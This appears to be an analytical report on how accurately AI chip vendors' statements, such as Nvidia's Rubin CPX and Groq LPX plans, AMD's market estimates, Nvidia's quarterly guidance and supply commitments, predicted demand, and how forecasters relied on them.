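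NVIDIA (2025) advertised a cabinet combining 144 of these chips with 72 Rubin packages as 7.5 times as powerful as a Blackwell Ultra cabinet. That figure compares Rubin's sparse speed with Blackwell's dense speed. Dense figures for both, from Patel and colleagues, give a gain of about 4.9 times. NVIDIA also promised $5 billion in token revenue for every $100 million invested. Its engineering blog gave more cautious figures, a return of 30 to 50 times and "as much as" $5 billion. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times what it spent on computing and infrastructure. That spending covers more than serving customers, so the ratios measure different things, but adjusting for this would be unlikely to close so large a gap.

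Outside analysts were as enthusiastic as Nvidia. Patel and colleagues called the chip "a game changer" and ranked it second in importance only to the 72-GPU cabinet. They expected it to send Nvidia's competitors "back to the drawing board", because any vendor without its own prefill chip would leave customers with inefficient systems. A rival that acted on this forecast would have begun designing a type of chip that Nvidia soon set aside.

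*Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huang's March 2026 slides dropped Rubin CPX, which was designed for the prefill phase of inference, and instead featured Groq 3 LPX, which is designed for decode.

### Groq 3 LPX

Groq was a start-up that made chips only for inference. On 24 December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire several of its leaders, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. A Groq investor told CNBC that the deal was worth $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025).

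Groq's chip, the LPU, keeps its working data in memory on the chip itself. Buck said this memory is seven times as fast as a GPU's HBM, but each chip holds only 500 megabytes. Matching the memory capacity of one Rubin GPU would take more than 570 LPUs. SemiAnalysis judged that LPUs alone could generate text very quickly but could not serve large numbers of users economically.

Nvidia solved this by dividing the writing phase too. For each token, a model alternates between attention, which uses the notes on earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which apply fixed parameters. The Rubin GPUs store the notes and handle attention, while the LPUs hold the fixed parameters and run the feed-forward layers. The two kinds of chip exchange intermediate results at every layer. According to Buck, two cabinets of LPUs and one of Rubin can do work that would otherwise need dozens of LPU cabinets. SemiAnalysis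 traces the method to the earlier research systems MegaScale-Infer and Step-3, so Nvidia was adopting an idea that others had already published.

Huang advertised a 35-fold gain in output per megawatt from adding LPX to Rubin in the most expensive tier of service, where users receive tokens fastest. He advised customers with ordinary workloads to buy only Rubin, and those with a lot of coding work to devote perhaps a quarter of a data centre to LPX. Buck said LPX "will not add value" for chatbots, including reasoning chatbots, or for recommendation systems and deep research.

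The market for LPX therefore depends on how many people will pay for speed. Huang suggested that a premium service might one day charge $150 per million tokens, and that a researcher might use 50 million tokens a day. That comes to $7,500 a day for each researcher, though Huang thought a research team would hardly notice the cost.

Nvidia kept to its schedule for LPX. Huang had said it would ship in the second half of 2026, probably around the third quarter, and on 24 August Nvidia announced that it was in full production, with the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt it. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it generated 3,400 tokens a second after prompts of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest competitor. The test used Gemma 4 31B, a model with about 31 billion parameters that would fit in a quarter of one LPX cabinet's memory in FP8, whereas Buck had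 promoted the system for models with one or two trillion parameters.

### Was the forecast wrong, or only the product?

Buck told reporters that Nvidia had "pulled" CPX to concentrate on LPX because it could bring out only so many chips in one year. He said CPX was "still a good idea" and that Nvidia would consider it again for the next generation. He argued that prefill affects only the wait for the first token, which an operator can shorten by adding ordinary GPUs, including older ones, because reading a prompt is easy to divide among many chips. A special chip helps more with generating the output, because that work is hard to divide.

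All of this was as true in September 2025 as in March 2026. In between, Nvidia acquired Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, which gave it a strong reason to feature the result in its next presentation. Supply gave it another reason. SemiAnalysis points out that Samsung makes the LPU on a production line with spare capacity and that the chip needs no HBM, so Nvidia can sell it without giving up any Rubin GPUs. CPX also avoided HBM, but it used Rubin's design and would presumably have competed with Rubin for TSMC's scarce capacity.

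In *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, Zuhair instead attributes the change to customers, who he says had stopped prioritising long prompts and now cared more about the wait for the first token. This is hard to believe, because CPX was meant to shorten that wait. He also reports that a similar chip may return with Feynman in 2028, possibly with HBM in place of the gaming memory.

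Nvidia expected coding agents to work with very long inputs, and that forecast has held up well so far. In March 2026 Buck was describing models that would handle 400,000 to 500,000 tokens of context. But an agent that has 100,000 tokens in its history and adds 2,000 at each step can reuse the stored results of processing the earlier tokens, so only about 2 percent of its input needs new processing. AI companies already charge much less for reused input. This reuse weakens the case for a prefill chip even if inputs keep growing, a point Buck did not mention.

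The vendor's forecast was correct, but it erred in going from that forecast to a particular product, and outsiders could easily have made the same mistake. A forecaster who saw the CPX announcement could reasonably have concluded that AI companies would be using prefill chips by 2027. The safer conclusion was that prompts were getting longer and that operators would separate prefill from decode, which they were already doing with ordinary GPUs.

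Large customers may yet settle on a different design. In August 2026, OpenAI published test results for its own inference chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. OpenAI says its design combines speed and efficiency in a single chip, whereas Nvidia now pairs two chips. OpenAI's decision to develop the chip is better evidence that inference matters than any vendor's keynote, because OpenAI will be paying to run its own models on it.

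Nvidia also builds some features before anyone can use them. Buck said the company had a working prototype that links 576 GPUs, eight times as many as its current cabinet. "The models today don't benefit from that, but the models tomorrow will," he said, and called it a "chicken-and-egg relationship". Nvidia shows the hardware early so that developers can design models for it.

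## Have vendors' forecasts of demand for AI chips come true?

Since 2023, AMD and Nvidia have mostly underestimated demand for AI chips. AMD's first estimate of the accelerator market implied 2025 sales a third as large as the figure it later gave, and Nvidia has beaten its own guidance in each of the five quarters to October 2026. It is too early to judge the forecasts that matter most, for 2027 and 2030. Nvidia also now helps finance some of the customers whose orders are supposed to support its forecasts.

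### AMD's market estimates

In June 2023 Lisa Su said that the market for data-centre accelerators was worth about $30 billion that year and would grow 50 percent a year, to $150 billion in 2027. By December she had raised the 2023 figure to $45 billion and the growth rate to 70 percent, which raised her 2027 forecast to $400 billion, according to Zafar (2023), in *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*.

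Su's June forecast of 50 percent annual growth from $30 billion implied a market of about $68 billion in 2025, and her December forecast of 70 percent annual growth from $45 billion implied $130 billion. GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030* reports that Su later put the 2025 market at $200 billion, so the June forecast was about a third of the outcome and the December forecast about two-thirds. The $200 billion is AMD's own figure, but it is unlikely to be much too high, because Nvidia alone sold roughly $190 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2026.

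AMD's June estimate was too low even for 2023, since AMD raised its figure for that year by half within six months. The December forecast probably also started from too low a figure. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2023 was $14.5 billion, an annual rate of $58 billion, which already exceeded AMD's 2023 figure for the entire market. Growth of 70 percent a year from that rate would have reached $168 billion by late 2025, closer to the outcome than AMD's forecast was.

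| Date | AMD's estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $150 billion in 2027 | Accelerators |
| December 2023 | $400 billion in 2027 | Accelerators |
| October 2024 | $500 billion in 2028 | Accelerators |
| November 2025 | $1 trillion in 2030 | Accelerators, server processors and some networking chips |
| July 2026 | $1.4 trillion in 2030 | Accelerators |
| September 2026 (reported) | $2 trillion in 2030 | "AI chips", scope unclear |

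AMD's headline forecast has risen 13-fold, but much of the rise comes from moving the target year. In a market that grows 45 percent a year, moving the date from 2027 to 2030 triples the figure even if the outlook is unchanged. In November 2025, AMD also began to include processors and networking chips in the forecast (The Next Platform, *AMD*, 2025).

It is fairer to compare estimates for the same year and the same products. Su's July 2026 path, from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, passes through about $430 billion in 2027 and $630 billion in 2028. Her earlier estimates for those years were $400 billion and $500 billion, so AMD had raised its forecast by somewhere between a tenth and a quarter. (The stated growth rate of 45 percent gives slightly lower figures, because it does not quite reach $1.4 trillion.)

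This comparison assumes steady growth, but The Next Platform points out that a compound rate doesn't show the peaks and valleys in between. Su expected faster growth in the early years, and Nvidia's sales suggest that she was right. If Nvidia meets its guidance for January 2027, its data-centre revenue for the year will be about $390 billion. Nvidia alone would then come close, a year early, to AMD's forecast for the whole market in 2027, although its figure includes networking and processors.

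The September figure may not be a new forecast. *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion* (2026), from the investor website SentiSense, presents it as an increase, but GamesBeat reported that Su had already described a $2 trillion opportunity at the July event. SentiSense also says that AMD raised its estimate for server processors from $60 billion to $220 billion, although Su had given $200 billion in July.

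### How Su remembered the series

In November 2025 Su told financial analysts that AMD had started with a forecast of $300 billion, then raised it to $400 billion and $500 billion. She recalled that many of them had thought the numbers too high, and concluded that AMD had been "closer to right than wrong". Her account left out her first forecast, of $150 billion, which made AMD's forecasts look bold and vindicated. AMD was about to enter the market when she made that first forecast, and it underestimated the market's size two years later by a factor of three.

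She was probably just misremembering, since she prefaced the figure with "I think". Still, a forecaster who relied on her speech for the history would think AMD's estimates had been much more stable than they were.

AMD's early estimates were too low, which is surprising because vendors have reasons to exaggerate the size of their markets. AMD may have kept them low because investors would have dismissed a larger number. Su said she based her estimates on long discussions with customers about their computing needs, but in 2023 the customers probably did not know how much they would need.

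### Market size and a vendor's own sales

Even a perfect estimate of the market would not have predicted AMD's revenue. The Next Platform estimated that AMD sold about $6.2 billion of AI GPUs in 2025, or 3 percent of the $200 billion market. In November 2025 Su forecast that AMD's data-centre AI revenue would grow by more than 80 percent a year over the next three to five years, which would mean about $20 billion in 2027. By September 2026, according to SentiSense, AMD was aiming for a little over $40 billion from AI GPUs in 2027 and about $70 billion from its whole data-centre business. Those targets are far more useful to a forecaster than the $2 trillion figure, because they can be checked when AMD reports its 2027 results in early 2028.

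Intel missed its 2024 sales target for AI chips, while AMD beat its own. Intel expected to sell more than $500 million of its Gaudi accelerators, less than 1 percent of the roughly $77 billion market that AMD's December 2023 market forecast implied for the year. In October 2024 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told investors that the company would miss the target. He blamed the transition between Gaudi generations and software that customers found hard to use. AMD first forecast $2 billion in sales for the same year, raised that forecast several times and sold more than $5 billion.

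Intel missed a small sales target for its Gaudi accelerators in a year when buyers could not get enough accelerators, so a boom does not raise every vendor's sales. Gaudi had the same handicap as Itanium, because customers had to adapt their software to an unfamiliar design.

### Nvidia's quarterly guidance

Nvidia's guidance is easier to score because it covers the company's own revenue a few weeks or months ahead. The table gives figures in billions of dollars, mostly from Nvidia's quarterly announcements. The October 2025 guidance is from Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*, and the July 2026 guidance is from Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*. The last two columns are simple forecasts that any outsider could have made at the time. One assumes that revenue grows as fast as it did in the previous quarter. The other raises Nvidia's guidance by the same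 percentage that Nvidia beat it by the last time.

| Quarter ending | Guidance | Result | Beat | Same growth as last quarter | Guidance plus last beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 5.6% | 49.6 | |
| January 2026 | 65.0 | 68.1 | 4.8% | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| April 2026 | 78.0 | 81.6 | 4.6% | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| July 2026 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 5.7% | 97.8 | 95.2 |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 115.8 | 7.3% | 113.4 | 114.2 |
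| January 2027 | 130.0 | | | 139.5 | 139.4 |

Taken literally, the guidance was less accurate than the trend in four quarters out of five. The exception was the October 2025 quarter. Growth had slowed to 6 percent in mid-2025, so the trend pointed to $49.6 billion, but Nvidia forecast $54.0 billion, and growth jumped to 22 percent. Its managers evidently foresaw part of an acceleration that the trend could not show.

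The corrected guidance was more accurate than the trend in all four quarters where both are available, and it was never off by more than 1.5 percent. So Nvidia's guidance does contain inside information, though the correction fails when demand drops suddenly, as it did in 2018 and 2022.

Professional analysts seem not to make this correction. According to Gerut, they expected $92.2 billion for the July quarter, about 1 percent above guidance. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) gives their October figure as $109.1 billion, also about 1 percent above guidance. After a year of beats of around 5 percent, the consensus was still little more than a copy of the company's own number, so it is not independent evidence for that number.

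### Half a trillion, then a trillion

In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia could already see $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin sales between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026. Part of this was not a forecast, because Nvidia had already sold about $131 billion of data-centre products in the nine months to October 2025, many of them Blackwell systems. Its data-centre revenue for the two years to January 2027 is on course to reach about $585 billion. Some of that comes from older chips and other products, but Nvidia will very probably beat the $500 billion.

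In March 2026 he raised the figure to at least $1 trillion, through 2027. That was also slightly below what the existing trend predicted. Nvidia's revenue had been $216 billion in fiscal 2026 and had grown 73 percent year over year in the latest quarter. Two more years at that rate would have brought three-year revenue to about $1.24 trillion, including some $1.1 trillion from data centres. The forecast did show that Nvidia expected no slowdown, though many analysts still expected one.

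### The first year-ahead forecast

Nvidia's August 2026 forecast of about 70 percent growth was well above the 44 percent, or about $570 billion, that those analysts had expected for fiscal 2028. On 17 November Kress raised the forecast to 75 percent.

The timing gives some reason for caution. Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the stock had fallen more than 36 percent in a month (Oreskovic 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Kress, who was acting as chief executive as well as finance chief, badly needed to reassure investors. But NVIDIA announced that the board had reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Kress repeated the 75 percent on 1 December, when she was only finance chief again. More than half of the increase in dollars also came from better results in the current year, which raised the base for the percentage.

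If Nvidia meets its January guidance, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion, which helps to show how bold the forecast is.

| Assumption about fiscal 2028 | Revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter matches the $130 billion forecast for January 2027 | $520 billion | 23% |
| Analysts before August 2026 | about $570 billion | 44%, from a lower base |
| Nvidia in August 2026 | $690–700 billion | 70%, from a lower base |
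| Nvidia in November 2026 | about $741 billion | 75% |
| Revenue keeps growing 20% a quarter, as in the past five | about $837 billion | 98% |

If Nvidia's quarterly sales stayed at the level it expects for the January quarter, its annual sales would still grow 23 percent. To reach 75 percent, sales would have to grow about 15 percent each quarter, which is slower than their recent growth. The analysts' forecast implied that growth would nearly stop within months. Nvidia's forecast is well above theirs but well below the trend, and the result will not be known until early 2028.

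Some public evidence points the same way. Kress told analysts in August that the five largest cloud companies would spend nearly $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of more than 60 percent. Huang said that the other half of Nvidia's business was growing 100 percent a year. If Nvidia's sales to each half grew at these rates, its total sales would grow about 80 percent. However, an investor who wants to confirm Nvidia's forecast should get the spending plans from the cloud companies themselves.

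### What the supply contracts add

Nvidia's supply commitments have grown much faster than its sales. The January 2026 figure comes from NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*.

| Date | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $95 billion | $68 billion | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $82 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96 billion | 2.9 |
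| October 2026 | $390 billion | $116 billion | 3.4 |

These sums are not fully binding. In its quarterly report for July, NVIDIA (2026) says its agreements let suppliers buy materials according to criteria that Nvidia sets. In some cases Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before placing a firm order, though it may have to pay for the change. It does not say how much of the $279 billion could be changed in this way. Nvidia also warns in the report that its estimates of demand can be inaccurate.

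A rough calculation partly supports Kress's view that the commitments justify confidence in the 70 percent forecast. At the profit margins she expected, revenue of $695 billion would mean about $190 billion of product costs. In July Nvidia had contracted for $87 billion of supply due in fiscal 2028. It also had $32 billion of inventory and another $92 billion of supply due by January 2027, but it would need most of that for products sold before then. Nvidia therefore still had to secure a substantial part of the supply needed to meet the forecast. The $111 billion it added by October is consistent with Kress's decision to raise the forecast.

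Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers in October at $540 billion. The July total on the same basis was $422 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) lists $390 billion for supply and $102 billion for cloud services and data-centre leases, which leaves $48 billion unaccounted for. In July Nvidia had promised $25 billion of share purchases and $8 billion of capital spending, which probably explain most of the gap.

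Nvidia usually files its detailed quarterly report the day it announces results, but this time it had not done so by 1 December, when Kress said the report was nearly complete. Until Nvidia files it, outsiders can't see when the $390 billion falls due or how the $540 billion breaks down. The total also seems to exclude guarantees, which as of August could have cost Nvidia up to $108.5 billion.

Totals differ depending on what they include. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, arrived at $581 billion in August by including $101 billion of shares that Nvidia already owned. Nvidia has spent that money, so the risk is different from that of a promise to buy memory in 2028.

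### Customers that Nvidia helps to pay

Nvidia's growth increasingly comes from customers that cannot yet fund all their purchases themselves. In the July 2026 quarter, its sales to the largest cloud companies grew 13 percent from the previous quarter, while sales to everyone else grew 25 percent. Nvidia writes that AI clouds (smaller companies that rent out GPUs) and model developers lack the credit to secure the infrastructure they need.

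Nvidia helps them in several ways:

- It buys shares. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, out of $99 billion in equity investments overall.
- It guarantees rent. If OpenAI defaults on its leases at a planned site in Ohio, Nvidia will cover defined parts of the rent and power bills, up to $105 billion. In return, the site will use almost only Nvidia's systems.
- It promises to be a tenant. Some AI clouds buy Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia agrees to rent capacity from them, typically for six years. The clouds can rent that capacity to someone else if they get a better price. These promises came to $36 billion in July.
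- It brings in lenders. Nvidia announced partnerships with six investment firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

The guarantee for the Ohio site could support about $170 billion in Nvidia sales. That is what Nvidia would receive for the first set of equipment if it filled the site's 4.25 gigawatts of capacity at the $40 billion per gigawatt that Kress gave for Vera Rubin. Kress also said that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments amount to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030. At the Blackwell and Vera Rubin rates, those systems would be worth $300 billion to $480 billion, many times the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

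Critics call this circular financing, because a vendor's money comes back to it as sales. Huang called the criticism "ridiculous". In July 2026 the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default rose to a record $82,000 a year for every $10 million of debt, according to *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026). Even at that price, investors were treating a default as very unlikely.

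Kress gave a fuller answer in August, arguing that the developers' technology and customer growth were proven, that only a shortage of computing was holding them back, and that Nvidia could move the equipment to other customers if a developer failed. She said developers that Nvidia expects to support financially would account for roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, and customers with strong credit, or a backer with strong credit, would account for the rest.

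That number allows a rough test of how much the forecast depends on financing. The supported demand would be a quarter of $741 billion, or about $185 billion. Without it, Nvidia would have revenue of $556 billion and growth of 31 percent, which is close to the $570 billion in revenue that analysts expected before August. The actual loss could be smaller, because other customers are waiting for chips and would take some of those the developers gave up. But the developers also rent computing from the large cloud companies, which would need fewer chips if the developers failed.

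Nvidia's own cash covers part of the developers' purchases, but most of the money comes from other investors and lenders. Kress said that independent lenders judge each deal with the AI clouds on its merits, but also that Nvidia's promise of minimum revenue gives them the confidence to lend. Their willingness to lend therefore partly reflects Nvidia's credit and is not independent evidence of AI demand.

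One criticism, noted by Tunguz, is that Nvidia's customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45. Kress attributed the increase to longer payment terms for financially strong customers that had placed large orders, so it is not a sign that weak customers were struggling to pay.

Like the supply contracts, the guarantees are better evidence of what Nvidia believes than of what customers want. Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27* (2026) remarks that a supplier of complete systems has to get increasingly involved in its customers' business to keep them healthy. The guarantees are risky because a fall in AI demand would lead customers to default together, just as the equipment lost its resale value, so Nvidia could not count on moving it elsewhere.

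### What a shortage hides

Supply limited the 70 percent forecast, and Kress expected the shortage to last at least through January 2028. Until it ends, a correct revenue forecast will mainly show that Nvidia knows how much its suppliers can deliver.

Kress said customers' own forecasts implied 100 percent growth, but nobody can score that figure, because a 75 percent rise in Nvidia's sales would be consistent with demand growth of 76, 100 or 200 percent. Customers may also have overstated their needs to get a larger share of scarce chips.

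A shortage would also hide the beginning of a decline in demand. Suppose customers want to buy $200 of chips for every $170 Nvidia can deliver. Demand could fall by 15 percent without reducing Nvidia's sales. The first visible signs would probably be shorter waiting times or lower rental prices for GPUs.

The boom also makes forecasting skill hard to measure. Demand for accelerators has risen steeply every year since 2023, so anyone who predicted large increases was right. Nvidia's five beats in a row have largely the same cause, so they should count as closer to one success than to five. A good record would include a correctly predicted turning point, but Nvidia's guidance missed the falls of 2018 and 2022.

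### DeepSeek and the claim that cheaper AI raises demand

In January 2025 investors briefly thought that another fall in demand had begun. DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's, and had reported that the final training run of its base model cost less than $6 million. If AI could be that cheap, developers might need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's stock fell 17 percent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

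Nvidia replied that running such models takes large numbers of its GPUs. Su and others in the industry argued that lower costs would bring in more users. Some cited the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

The argument holds only if use grows enough to outweigh the drop in computing per answer. If each answer needs a tenth as much computing, people have to ask for more than ten times as many answers before total demand for computing rises. If they ask for five times as many, demand halves despite the growth in use.

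The vendors' prediction came true. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from about $39 billion at the time of the DeepSeek scare to $57 billion by October 2025 and $116 billion by October 2026. Growth was slow in mid-2025, but a major reason was the US restriction on H20 sales to China. Investors who sold because they expected demand to collapse were wrong, at least over the next two years.

The argument that more efficient AI would reduce demand for chips may still have been partly sound, because the sales figures fit three explanations. Cheaper answers may have brought in enough new use to outweigh the savings, as the vendors claimed. Or AI may have become more useful, since reasoning models and agents arrived in the same period, need much more computing for each task, and would have raised demand at any price. (DeepSeek's R1 was a reasoning model, so DeepSeek contributed to both the savings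 and the extra use.) Or demand may have been lower than it would have been without the efficiency gains, with the chip shortage hiding the difference.

The vendors would also have given the same reply whether or not they believed it. In August 2026 Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, asked Huang whether the rise of open models, which anyone can download and run, was good or bad for Nvidia. Huang answered that the use of open and closed models was "skyrocketing" and that nearly all open models ran on Nvidia's chips. He may well be right, but he would be very unlikely to tell investors that cheaper open models would hurt sales, even if he believed it.

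A better test will come when customers can buy all the chips they want. If another advance like DeepSeek's then cuts the cost of an answer and cloud companies' spending on computing still rises, the vendors' argument will have much stronger support.

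## What has happened when AI forecasters relied on vendor statements?

Forecasters who used vendors' statements to predict chip purchases have mostly been right or too cautious. They have done worse at predicting the size of training runs, which depends on choices that chip vendors do not make.

### AMD's market forecast in *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that predicted training clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars. To show that companies would spend that much, he cited AMD's forecast of a $400 billion accelerator market in 2027. He inferred from it that total AI spending would exceed $700 billion, which was close to his own estimate. He added that AMD was surely less convinced than he was that human-level AI was imminent.

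Aschenbrenner assumed AMD's forecast was cautious, and it does seem to have been too low. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of the essay's predictions, counts it in his favour that AMD reaffirmed the forecast and later raised it, but a vendor's second estimate cannot confirm its first. Purchases are better evidence. The five largest cloud companies are spending nearly $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Some of that money is not for AI, but total AI spending has probably still passed $700 billion, one year early.

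Aschenbrenner's political predictions, which did not rely on AMD's forecast, have been less accurate. He expected the US government to nationalise the leading AI laboratories, and he suggested that nobody would "do the Manhattan Project in the UAE". Developers have since begun building a site there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips to one company in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia.

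### Expected chip generations in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years. Dean (2025) supplied its hardware numbers in *Compute Forecast*. He predicted that the world's AI computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total speed), would grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

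Dean split the forecast growth of 2.25 times a year into better chips (1.35 times) and more chips (1.65 times). He estimated the improvement in chips by extrapolating a historical trend from Epoch AI, and used vendors' plans only as a check. The trend agreed with the published speed of Blackwell and with the plans for Rubin. He called the Rubin plans rumoured, although Nvidia had presented Rubin on stage a few weeks earlier.

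The second factor depended more on what suppliers said. TSMC planned to expand advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory, by a factor of 1.6 a year. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, expected demand to grow at the same rate. Dean assumed that both industries would beat these figures and double their output each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer parts are harder to make, to get about 1.65.

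Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that vendors had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were running, so he was very close. But he seems to have made two errors that cancelled out: his starting total was too high and his growth rate was too low. Epoch AI also finds that installed computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it grew that fast in 2025, the world started the year with about 6 million, not the 8.5 million Dean assumed. Another two years at that rate would take the total past 200 million by the end of 2027, twice his forecast, even though he had raised the suppliers' figures.

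Dean's predictions about the leading AI company's computing have held up too. He expected it to spend $40 billion on computing in 2026 and to use about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion this year and, according to Epoch AI, expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

Dean was less accurate about Rubin itself. He expected it to reach 6 petaflops in FP16, from a larger die, a newer manufacturing process and small design gains. That would normally mean 12 petaflops in FP8, but Rubin reaches 17.5. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from hardware data, wrote in a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, which puts its 16-bit speed at about 4 petaflops. Dean's forecast was therefore 50 percent too high for developers who train in 16 bits and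 about a third too low for those who train in FP8.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which estimates each region's share of computing until 2031, later drew heavily on Dean's projections. If the two forecasts agree, that adds little confidence, because both rest partly on TSMC's and SK Hynix's expansion plans.

### Nvidia's chief on Moore's law, and AGI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders use vendors' remarks to argue that progress will be slow. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and multiply the probabilities of ten necessary steps to estimate a 0.4 percent chance of it by 2043. One step is that the cost of running such an AI falls below $25 an hour, which they consider 16 percent likely.

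The forecasters quote Huang, who said in 2022 that Moore's law now meant a doubling every five years instead of a tenfold gain. They also quote the technology chiefs of AMD and of ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. They argue that such executives "have every incentive to be publicly overoptimistic", so people should believe them when they admit to a slowdown. The forecasters acknowledge that they mildly cherry-picked the quotations.

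The reasoning works for ASML, whose customers pay for smaller transistors. It is weaker for Huang, because Nvidia's chips get faster mainly through their design, and a customer who believes that ordinary processors have stopped improving has a reason to buy GPUs. Huang was probably right about transistors, but he was not speaking against his company's interest.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate on published specifications and prices, not on the quotations. They calculated that the H100 did 2.1 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the A100, released about three years earlier. That is growth of about 27 percent a year, or 38-fold over 15 years, and they settled on a range of 10-fold to 100-fold. The longer record compiled by Del Sozzo and colleagues gives about 37 percent a year, or about 110-fold over the same period.

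Even much faster chips would barely have changed their conclusion. The table recalculates it from their own probabilities.

| Assumption about chips by 2043 | Chance of running AGI for under $25 an hour | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| Their mix of outcomes | 16% | 0.4% |
| Certain to be 100 times as cost-effective | 20% | 0.5% |
| Certain to be 1,000 times as cost-effective | 30% | 0.8% |
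| Running cost is no obstacle at all | 100% | 2.5% |

Most of the pessimism in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast comes from multiplying the other nine probabilities. Within the chip step, the largest uncertainty is how much computing an AGI would need. They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and thought an AGI might need from less than a hundred-thousandth of that to 100,000 times as much. They were nearly certain that if AGI became affordable by 2043, it would be because models needed far less computing than a brain.

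### Huawei's roadmap and US export controls

In September 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published a roadmap for its Ascend accelerators (Gordon 2025, *Huawei reveals plans for new Ascend AI chips and superclusters*). Commentators soon used the roadmap to argue for opposite conclusions about US restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.

*The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*, a 2025 opinion article in RealClearMarkets, claimed that Huawei's roadmap "shatters the illusion" that US export controls could contain China. It cited the four new generations of chips planned by 2028 and Huawei's plan to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, concluded in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay. He published it in December 2025, after the Trump administration announced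 that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China.

The opinion article compared Huawei with its own past, while McGuire compared it with Nvidia. He combined both companies' published specifications with estimates of how many chips each could make. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he explained that what matters is total computing power, which is the quality of the chips times their quantity. He found that Huawei was falling further behind, and that the performance gap could reach 17 times by the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Council*.

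Huawei has kept to its roadmap so far and has moved part of it forward. At its September 2026 conference, it announced that the Ascend 960DT would come out in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned. According to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company also said that customers had begun using systems built from the Ascend 950 at commercial scale. The largest such system, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, was to have 8,192 chips, compared with 1,024 in the machine Huawei exhibited in July.

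Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at the same conference that supply could not keep up with demand. The company will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest chips this year. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts this at under 1 percent of the computing capacity that Huawei's US competitors produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

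These estimates are compatible. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so 750,000 of them equal about 375,000 H100s. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold in 2026, from 20 million H100 equivalents to 66 million, Huawei's newest chips will be 0.8 percent of the roughly 46 million added. Chip counts that aren't adjusted for speed give a very different impression. The research firm IDC counted 4 million accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, of which Chinese companies shipped 41 percent and Huawei alone shipped 812,000.

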